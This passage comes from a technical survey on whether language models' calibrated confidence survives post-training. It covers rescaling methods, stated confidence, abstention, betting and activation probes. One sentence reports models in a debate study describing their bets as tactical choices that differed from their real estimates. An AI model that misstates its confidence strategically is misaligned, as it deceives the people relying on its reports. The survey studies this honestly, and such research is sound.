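| Llama 2 Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.298, 0.313 | 0.270, 0.295 | 0.125, 0.227 | 0.249 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, TriviaQA | 0.221, 0.239 | 0.187, 0.224 | 0.069, 0.217 | 0.242 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507, 0.480 | 0.492, 0.463 | 0.197, 0.264 | 0.218 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, TriviaQA | 0.150, 0.200 | 0.065, 0.185 | 0.061, 0.200 | 0.218 |

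The gains in ECE are large, but the Brier scores are less impressive. On MMLU, the corrected 7B model scores only a little better than it would with the same confidence in every answer, and on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, it scores worse than it would that way. On TriviaQA, the 13B model has a better Brier score with one temperature than with many.

The single temperature had a much smaller effect here than T = 2.5 had for Kadavath and colleagues. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues fitted it to long example answers, in which most tokens have little to do with facts.

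### What the correction brings with it

Success with a single temperature is fairly good evidence that the model's output still contained useful differences in confidence, because one number can't create them. Success with the per-token method is weaker evidence. Its calibration head is a full transformer layer, like the 32 in Llama 2 7B, so it has about 200 million weights, and it was trained on examples of where the model goes wrong. It could have learned which kinds of question are hard and lowered the confidence on those, even if post-training had destroyed the base model's credences.

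Xie and colleagues' comparisons reduce this worry but don't remove it. A linear head reached an ECE of 0.140 on MMLU, close to the transformer's 0.125, so most of the transformer's capacity was unnecessary. The choice of loss mattered more. The ECE was 0.226 with the ordinary log loss and 0.149 with label smoothing, which pulls every target part of the way towards a uniform distribution whether or not the model was right. Most of the gain over the log loss therefore didn't depend on treating the model's errors differently from its right answers. Because the head reads activations, even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the output alone still had the information.

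A correction is generally weaker evidence that the credences survived if it fits more numbers or learns from more correct answers. Sahoo's matrix scaling, which fits 20 numbers using 200 correct answers, falls between the two methods.

Information can also come from the base model. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the assistant's answer to its base model and uses the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This cuts the ECE by more than half on average across three assistants and five datasets, without needing labelled correct answers. The method is useful for anyone who has both models, but the confidence comes entirely from the base model, so its success is no evidence that the assistant still has the old credences.

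### Fitting the temperature to the base model

A more informative test uses the base model only to choose the temperature. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, start from the T that minimises the average of

KL(p_base ‖ softmax(z_assistant / T))

over a set of questions without known answers. One number can't smuggle in the base model's credence on each question, so if the rescaled assistant came close to the base model everywhere, that would be strong evidence of survival.

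Rescaling doesn't always bring the assistant's probabilities close to the base model's. When Luo and colleagues fitted T this way, the assistant became underconfident, and they traced the problem to questions on which the two models choose different answers. If the base model favours A and the assistant favours B, no temperature can put A first, so the closest fit makes the assistant's distribution nearly flat. Including these questions raises the temperature for all the others. Luo and colleagues therefore fit T only on questions where the two models agree, a method they call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA).

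The best temperature for a question is finite only if the assistant's logits have a higher average when weighted by the base model's probabilities than when weighted equally. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive this exact condition in *SupportCal*, a follow-up by a different team to the paper by Luo and colleagues. The earlier paper states that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the assistant's choice a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options, but this holds only for two options, not in general. For example, if the logits are 5, 4, 0 and 0 and the base probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05, the averages are 3.8 and 2.25, so the best temperature is finite (about 2.9) even though 0.2 is below 1/4.

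DACA works about as well as fitting a temperature to correct answers when those are scarce. On MMLU, it cut the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for a temperature fitted to the small set of labelled questions in each subject. Luo and colleagues also applied it to versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of post-training, using MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions:

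| Stage | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO made the model much more overconfident, but after rescaling, its Brier score is the same as that of the version with only supervised fine-tuning. If DPO had made the model's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, the rescaled Brier score should have got worse, unless a rise in accuracy hid the effect. Most of the damage from DPO on these questions therefore looks like sharpening. Reinforcement learning added almost no further damage.

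Luo and colleagues don't report AUROC in their main results, but they show that answers above any given confidence threshold are more accurate after rescaling. This can happen without any improvement in ranking, because lowering every confidence leaves fewer answers above 0.9, and those are mostly the ones the model was surest of before.

The *SupportCal* paper reports that base and post-trained models chose different answers on a median of 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of questions from MathQA, a set of maths word problems. Leaving these questions out of the fit therefore discards a lot of data. Adding about half of them back improved calibration, but adding nearly all of them made it worse again. SupportCal therefore gives each one a weight, which is high if the base model gave the post-trained model's answer nearly as high a probability as its own and other base models of similar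 size did too. Across 12 models on MedMCQA, the average ECE was 0.319 without correction, 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with SupportCal.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* raises a different objection to DACA, that matching final probabilities ignores the changes post-training made to the intermediate layers.

### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering have gone through the heavy reinforcement learning that Kadavath and colleagues worried about. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine of them on maths and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. Their correction doesn't require knowing the right answers. They ask the model each calibration question twice, record whether the two answers agree, and fit a non-decreasing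 step function that maps a response's token probability to the rate of agreement. The function can give neighbouring confidences the same value, but it can't reverse their order.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one response | 0.197 | 0.655 | 0.222 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.647 | 0.167 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 0.090 | 0.836 | 0.125 |

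Recalibration removed about two-thirds of the calibration error but barely changed the AUROC. The token probabilities of a single response were a weak guide to which answers were right, and rescaling could not change that. The models did have such information, since the share of sampled answers that agreed with the response had a much higher AUROC. Similarly, the uncertainty of Llama 2's chat version appeared as inconsistency between wordings. In both cases, testing only the token probabilities of one answer would have underestimated how much the model's behaviour still revealed.

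Zollo and colleagues also found that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated on their tasks, unlike in the studies by Luo and by Tan. This may be because base models are bad at assessing long reasoning traces that they would not have written. If so, base models are least useful as a reference for the models with the most post-training.

### Moving a temperature to new questions

If post-training had multiplied every logit by one factor, the same temperature should work on every task, but usually it doesn't. Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the other three. The ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted on the same dataset. Their alternative method learns a linear map from the assistant's final hidden states to the base model's, and the choice of training dataset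 made almost no difference to its results.

Zollo and colleagues saw the same problem with their step function. When they fitted it on one maths dataset and applied it to another, the average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities. It still helped when they moved it between languages or between sets of factual questions. Many researchers refit for each task. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits new parameters for every model on every dataset, and defends this as ordinary practice, like adapting a general model to a new domain.

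It is tempting to conclude that post-training distorted the credences differently on each task. But a temperature fitted to correct answers can fail to transfer for another reason, which is that the base model may be well calibrated on one dataset and badly calibrated on another. Undoing the effect of post-training perfectly would then give a low ECE on the first and a high one on the second. Tan and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct suggest that this is part of the explanation. The table shows ECE:

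| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted to correct answers | Base model's probability for the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.246 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.187 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.296 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 |

A fairer test of whether the distortion is uniform is to find the temperature that best matches the post-trained model's probabilities to the base model's on each task. The seven-task comparison of Llama 2 Chat 70B with its base model did this, and the best temperature still varied widely across tasks, so the sharpening wasn't uniform, at least in that model.

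### Ordering and individual values

When a single temperature repairs calibration over a wide range of confidence, the output must still rank answers by certainty to some degree, though perhaps less well than the base model does. On MMLU, Tan and colleagues compare DACA's rescaled confidence with the base model's probability for the same answers, so accuracy is equal on both sides. The base model's Brier score is better each time, at 0.147 against 0.180 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.147 against 0.162 for Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.172 against 0.190 for Olmo 2 7B. The ECEs differ by only 0.01 to 0.03, and miscalibration that small adds little to a Brier score. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from discrimination, meaning that the base model's probabilities separate the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones better than the assistant's own rescaled probabilities do.

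Good calibration after rescaling is even weaker evidence about individual probabilities. On Natural Questions, the temperature that lowers the ECE to 0.046 is very unlikely to reproduce the base model's probabilities, since those have an ECE of 0.246. On the 29% to 47% of questions where the assistant's most probable answer differs from the base model's, no temperature can reproduce the base model's distribution, although the two distributions could still be close where the base model gave its top answers nearly equal probabilities.

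Luo and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o shows most clearly that rescaling can improve a model's calibration by matching credences the model never had. GPT-4o has no public base model, so they fitted its temperature to base models from other developers. Its ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B as the reference, to 0.078 with Qwen2.5 7B and to 0.080 with Llama 3 8B.

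## Asking the model how confident it is

Rescaling adjusts the probabilities of an answer's tokens, but a model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. If post-training sharpened the answer probabilities without changing the model's ability to judge answers, its stated confidence might still reflect the base model's uncertainty. Wagner and Abend would look for an assistant's credence in its stated confidence rather than in its token probabilities.

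### Stated confidence in 2023

The best-known evidence that asking works comes from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five models trained with RLHF, all long superseded, on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). One prompt asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as an estimate of the model's own answer probability, because many of these models did not expose token probabilities. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, in that order:

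| Model | Ten sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.256, 0.451 | 0.068, 0.234, 0.389 | 0.054, 0.065, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.219, 0.445 | 0.024, 0.201, 0.350 | 0.041, 0.056, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.216, 0.432 | 0.049, 0.265, 0.440 | 0.075, 0.151, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.181, 0.409 | 0.072, 0.204, 0.345 | 0.072, 0.048, 0.274 |
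| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.151, 0.266, 0.405 | 0.071, 0.196, 0.386 | 0.069, 0.105, 0.231 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons with one guess and in 14 of the 15 with four guesses. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first did not help. Letting the model choose a phrase such as "Almost certain" worked about as well as asking for a number.

The comparison somewhat favours stated confidence, because ten samples, like the twelve that Cox and colleagues drew, often can't tell a probability of 0.95 from near-certainty. When all ten agree, the estimate is exactly 1, which no temperature can lower. (Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with GPT-3.5, and calibration did not meaningfully improve.)

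Most of the gain also came from a change in the overall level of confidence. On SciQ, asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one cut its ECE from 0.234 to 0.065, but its Brier score after temperature scaling only fell from 0.214 to 0.209, compared with 0.223 for sampled answers. Dividing probability among four guesses probably lowers the top number on every question, which helps an overconfident model whether or not its confidence is lower on hard questions. On TriviaQA, stated confidence did clearly worse than sampling for two of the models. With one guess, Claude 1's Brier score after scaling was 0.160, compared with 0.117 for sampling, and Llama 2 Chat's was 0.186, compared with 0.156.

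TruthfulQA is the exception. GPT-4's Brier score after scaling was 0.362 with sampling but 0.227 with one stated guess, and the model chose noticeably less confident phrases than on the other two datasets. It may have doubted answers that it nonetheless gave every time, which would be a clear case of doubt that shows in stated confidence but not in samples. It may also have expressed less confidence because it recognised the style of a trick question.

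Tian and colleagues did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so their results can't show where the better numbers came from. The large differences between models suggest that skill at stating confidence depends on training. If post-training taught that skill, a model could give good numbers without using the base model's credences.

### Scoring the chosen answer or all four

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* seems to contradict this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same six pairs of base and tuned models about their confidence in MMLU answers in three ways. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. The other two methods ask for a percentage or for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows average ECE:

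| Version and prompt | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tuned, chat template, answer shown as the model's | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, chat template, answer shown as the user's | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Except in the last row, every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model under every method, with or without the chat template. Stated percentages, which had looked good in 2023, were the worst calibrated.

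Much of the conflict comes from what each team scored. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the model the four options one at a time, asked for its confidence in each, and scored all four replies. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that gives wrong options too much confidence gets a high error even if its confidence in its own choice is reasonable.

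Overconfidence in the chosen answers can explain only part of the 0.61. With the chat template, the six models picked the right letter on 73% of questions on average. A model that gave 100% confidence to every answer it chose would therefore have an ECE of 0.27 on those answers, which is the most that overconfidence could produce. Even then, scoring only the chosen answers would cut the reported figure by more than half. The rest comes from the other options. The four confidences for a question should add up to about 100%, but their average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. At 315%, the three options that the model did not choose must have received at least 72% each on average, although they were right only about 9% of the time.

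Scoring can even reverse which kind of confidence looks better. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, gives its chosen letter a token probability of 1, states 85% confidence in that choice, and states 60% for any other option that someone shows it:

| What counts towards ECE | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer only | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All four options | 0.13 | 0.41 |

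Token probabilities have an advantage in the second row because they must add up to 1 across the options, while confidences stated in separate replies about each option need not. Both papers' findings could be true of this model.

For the same reason, the 0.61 for percentages isn't comparable to the same paper's average of 0.22 for letter probabilities, which seems to cover only the chosen answers. Gemma 3 4B's error on P(True), for example, was 0.65, which is more than overconfidence in its chosen answers could produce.

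The same scoring rule applied to the tuned and base models, so it doesn't explain why the tuned models did worse, but it does affect what the finding means. Post-training may have made the models more willing to endorse any answer that appears in the conversation, which would raise the error on all four options without affecting how the models judge the answers they would give themselves. How the percentage is read may matter too. Tian and colleagues used the number the model wrote, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took the probability of each percentage from 0 to 100, subtracted its probability without the question, and chose the percentage with the highest result.

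The base models' stated percentages were also poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39, so they are a bad standard for judging whether a model's credences survived post-training. The probabilities a base model assigns to the answer letters are a better standard, but neither paper compares them with the assistant's stated confidence answer by answer.

### The same answer from two speakers

The last two rows of the table with the four versions come from an experiment in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. Average confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared as the model's own, by 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. The researchers call this "ownership bias". It also appeared on maths problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed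 options, and GPT-5.2 showed it too, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22.

In the percentage and phrase prompts, the wording of the question changed along with the label. The question referred to "your answer" when it was about the model's own turn and "the answer" when it was about the user's message. Either change could have caused part of the effect.

Credence in the claim that mercury is liquid at room temperature should sometimes depend on who made the claim, because the speaker can be evidence. If a reader who knows nothing about metals sees that a model with 75% accuracy answered "mercury" to a four-option question, and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, she should raise her credence in mercury from 0.25 to 0.75. If she had instead seen a transcript in which the model answered "lead", she should have raised her credence in lead to 0.75. Her credences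 across four such transcripts, one for each option, could reasonably total 300%, so a total above 100% isn't incoherent in itself when each number is based on a different conversation.

Unlike this reader, a model judging its own answer can consider the metals directly, and the earlier turn supposedly came from a model with the same knowledge. Learning that it answered "lead" should therefore add very little evidence, so an increase of 0.16 to 0.27 seems to reflect something else. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard, which requires the same result across paraphrases, supports this reading, although coherence is a matter of degree and the models differ a lot. When the answer appeared as the model's own, Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentage rose by only 0.015, while Qwen3 30B's rose by 0.354. On this test, Llama's percentage could count as a credence in the answer, but a large part of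 Qwen's depends on the role in which the answer appears.

Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the ECE of P(True) from 0.29 to 0.19, about halfway to the base models' 0.10. Since the weights stayed the same, this resembles the partial unmasking that Cox and colleagues achieved by rewording questions. But when three of every four answers shown are wrong, lowering every confidence would also reduce the error. For confidence expressed in phrases, the ECE fell to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34, so the change can't simply have restored what the base models would have stated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also generally saw no clear separation between the confidence given to right answers and to wrong ones.

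### Rewards for confident statements

Preference training is one possible reason for a rise in stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two models before and after preference training, one with PPO and the other with DPO. They asked each model to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before preference training and concentrated near the top afterwards. Each model rated only the answer it gave, so a willingness to endorse any option shown can't explain the rise.

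Leng and colleagues then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took pairs of answers from a standard reward-model benchmark, in which people had preferred one answer to the other, and attached random confidence scores. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with a score of 7 to 10 over the copy with 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

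Under the KL formula, such a bias would push up the stated number on every question. Suppose a model rates its answers either 5 or 9, and says 9 with probability 0.2 on a doubtful question and 0.8 on an easy one. If a 9 earns 3β more reward than a 5, training multiplies the odds of a 9 by about 20 on both questions, and the probabilities become 0.83 and 0.99. A reader of the text would nearly always see a 9. The digit probabilities would still differ between the two questions, so in this idealised case training masks the doubt, and anyone with access to the logits could find it.

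This explanation has a gap. Leng and colleagues point out that the datasets used to train reward models generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence score, so models may seldom have earned this bonus in ordinary training. They also trained their own models with PPO on prompts that never asked for confidence, and calibration still got worse. If reward bias is the cause there, it must have worked indirectly, perhaps through a preference for an assured tone. The stated confidence also became worse at discriminating between right and wrong answers, so either training did more than raise all the scores uniformly, or it packed them so tightly near the top that the text could no longer show the differences. Reward models can also learn to favour high scores only on good answers, which improves calibration, but a model trained that way may be learning new confidence rather than recovering what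 it had before.

### When every answer gets nearly 100%

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, shows how little the stated number can contain. He asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions, each with a request for an answer and a confidence percentage. The model got 57% of the answers right, and 97.7% of its stated confidences were at the ceiling. Several other signals from the same model separated right answers from wrong ones much better:

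| Signal | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of the first token's probabilities (entropy) | 0.701 |
| Probes on activations, depending on layer and position | 0.619 to 0.837 |

The probes learned from 2,000 questions with known answers, so they could have picked up signs of difficulty that aren't part of the model's own uncertainty. The entropy is computed from a single pass through the model, without known answers. Its AUROC of 0.701 is modest, but it shows that the model's output probabilities carried information missing from its stated percentage. Anyone who relied on this model's stated confidence alone would greatly overestimate how much of its earlier credences had been lost.

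Larger models don't necessarily avoid this problem. In a study of abstention described below, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers to a difficult multiple-choice test.

Stated confidence that is almost always near 100% also distorts measures built on it. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model has more confidence than it has, on average, in its right answers. On TriviaQA, 77.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors were delusions when measured by stated confidence, compared with 20.8% when measured by token probabilities. For Mistral 7B the figures were 91.8% and 31.7%, and for the larger Qwen2.5 72B they were much closer, at 29.8% and 23.4%. If a model states 100% almost every time and slightly less on a few right answers, its average for right answers falls just below 100%, and nearly every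 error counts as a delusion. The high rates for the 7B models may therefore reflect how rarely these models vary their stated confidence.

### Deployed systems in 2026

Outside researchers studying the strongest deployed systems have to rely mostly on stated confidence, and they can't compare it with the models' confidence before post-training. Their results show whether current assistants can express useful doubts.

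ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103. A person who could search the internet but had only a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the fifteen models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have earned by guessing at random and stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% for every answer would have given it a score of 0.143. Its 0.103 means that its confidence did distinguish between questions.

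The benchmark included questions that nobody could answer without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these, the models tended to state 25% confidence even though they picked the right option far more than a quarter of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as harmless underconfidence. The pattern also suggests that a stated 25% is sometimes a conventional way of saying "I am guessing" rather than an estimate.

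The same model's calibration can vary widely between tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top tenth of the confidence scale. It stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was "buried". *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence on the detection task was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Most models that the study tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 points, and stated nearly the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific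 forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model it tested was overconfident when predicting dates and yes-or-no outcomes.

This sensitivity to the task resembles the varying temperatures that the rescaling studies needed. A plausible reason is that multiple-choice questions with known answers are similar to the tasks models are trained on, though none of these studies tested that.

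The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis before the attempts were scored. Its average estimate was 0.617, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 0.5 every time. The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714, although this figure is rough because there were only nine successes. The success rate rose from 5% where the model estimated 0.50 to 0.59 to 38% where it estimated 0.80 to 0.89. This is the familiar pattern of confidence that is far too high but partly in the right order, here in stated numbers, which have no logits to rescale. The model was also forecasting its own success, which differs from judging its confidence in a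 finished answer.

### Abstaining

A credence should guide what its holder does, so if a model's stated confidence is a credence, it should predict when the model declines to answer.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. They collected answers to 1,000 four-option questions, along with the token probability of each answer and a separate rating of the model's confidence in it. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time. The token probability of its original answer, after temperature scaling, predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 0.77.

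The rescaled probabilities explained GPT-4o's abstentions better than the raw ones did, with a share of explained variation of 0.153 against 0.063. An interpretationist, who reads a model's credences from its behaviour, would take this as evidence that the flatter probabilities are closer to GPT-4o's credences than the near-certainties in its output. Part of the improvement may be statistical, since it is hard to fit a curve to numbers bunched just below 1. The temperature was also set using correct answers rather than a base model, so the result is some evidence of hidden doubt but doesn't show that this doubt was there before post-training.

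Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. Stated confidence still helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at 0.3 to 0.4.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with eight models. After a model had answered and rated its confidence, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The gap was about as large in reasoning models as in others. For temperature-scaled token probabilities, the average gap was close to zero.

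This gap could arise even if stated confidence measured only the evidence for an answer. If the model abstained whenever its rating fell below a threshold, the rating would predict abstention very well but correctness less well, because some confident answers are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings whatever they shared with the token probabilities. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand behind its answer.

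A stated confidence that predicts what the model will do, but has little to do with whether its answer is right, may still be a credence, since people also hold and act on beliefs with little evidence behind them. Post-training could have replaced the model's original credence with a new one that now governs part of its behaviour. The number could also reflect a general tendency towards caution or boldness that varies with the type of question. Deciding between these explanations would require running the same experiment on a base model, or on versions from successive stages of post-training.

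The removal step depends on token probabilities measuring the evidence well. They do this fairly well in the non-reasoning models, where they predicted correctness better than the ratings did (AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68). In reasoning models, the doubt is spread over a long chain of text, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven comparisons. For those models, stated confidence may be one of the more useful signals, whatever it measures.

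Xu and colleagues also found that, when their prompts allowed models to decline questions, the models were less likely to decline those they had got wrong with high confidence than those on which they had made ordinary errors.

### Bets and other decisions

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had models bet an imaginary currency on whether answers to 100 maths and logic questions were correct. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and bets below 1,000 coins about 74% of the time. Bet size was thus quite informative about confidence, although this was a small pilot study.

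Bets can also be strategic. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models in a debate wrote private notes and then placed a bet on winning. When the notes contained a number, the bet differed from it in roughly 9% to 18% of cases, depending on the experiment. In some notes, the model described its bet as a tactical choice that differed from its real estimate.

A stronger test is whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with one another. If someone's credences break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that each look fair to them but together lose money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) searched for such bets in forecasts from 15 models. GPT-OSS-120B made 14 related forecasts about a stock on each of 100 occasions, and the bookmaker's guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of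 the money staked, reaching 1% on six occasions. This model's forecasts were therefore incoherent by more than rounding could explain, but usually only slightly.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' stated probabilities match their decisions. Models were asked for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contained all the model's relevant information, also knowing the decision shouldn't help predict whether the patient had the disease. It did help, so the decisions reflected information missing from the stated probabilities, but the effect was small for the strongest models.

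Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each case, including requests for a probability, a yes-or-no decision and a bet at given odds. The cases came from kidney disease screening, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden opponent) and forecasts of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case, and tested whether the number inferred from some replies predicted the others. For the most capable models, the prediction correctly ranked the replies to two randomly chosen cases 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. Stated probabilities were among the better measures of the hidden number, especially in capable models.

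These results are more favourable than those from abstention, perhaps because the models judged different things. Kumaran's models rated answers they had just given, where the effect of ownership is strongest, while Smolin and Wilder's models judged events in the world. This test also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model could pass it with credences that are consistently too high.

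Smolin and Wilder also let a model begin to reason about a case, made several copies of the conversation at that point, and questioned each copy separately. The inferred belief changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so stated confidence, too, depends on when researchers ask.

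## Reading confidence from internal activations

An assistant's activations may encode uncertainty that its output doesn't show, as the probes on Gemma 3 4B suggested. Several teams have trained probes on base models and their tuned versions, but most of these probes are meant to detect truth, harm or human doubt, and few measure the model's own confidence.

### Training and testing a probe

Researchers usually build a probe for correctness in five steps:

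1. They have the model answer a large set of questions and label each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the question or the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is a list of 4,096 numbers, h.
3. They fit weights w and an offset b so that the probe's output, p = σ(w · h + b), comes as close as possible to the labels, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
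4. They repeat this for other layers and keep the layer that does best on a separate set of questions.
5. They test the finished probe on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The simplest way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. If a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, the weights would be (2, 0). An offset of −4 makes p equal 0.5 halfway between the two averages. A new answer with activations (2.5, 7) gets 2 × 2.5 − 4 = 1, and σ(1) = 0.73. The second activation has no effect because its weight is zero. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of what makes such probes work, uses a linear probe by default, also tries non-linear ones, and scores them by AUROC and ECE.

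A probe's score means little without baselines to compare it with. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, built groups of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. Their probe uses the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the end of the prompt to predict whether changing the detail will cut the model's probability for the right answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. They held out whole groups, because a probe trained on three versions of a problem might identify the fourth by its similarity to them. The probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier using only the words of the problem and 0.727 for one using only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The difference between the probe and the entropy classifier was not statistically significant.

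Both comparisons matter for whether credences survive post-training. A probe that does no better than the words may only be detecting topics on which the model is weak, and one that does no better than the output probabilities hasn't found anything hidden.

### Truth probes that carry over from the base model

The best evidence that post-training leaves much of a model's inner workings in place comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They had Llama 3.1 8B label simple statements, such as "The city of New York is in the United States", as true or false after seeing two true and two false examples. They recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". They did this separately for the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the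 fully tuned Instruct model, each time computing the direction from five sets of statements and testing it on a sixth.

If post-training had moved or erased the model's representation of truth, a probe from the base model should fail on the Instruct model. It did about as well as the Instruct model's own probe. The table shows accuracy on the Instruct model's activations:

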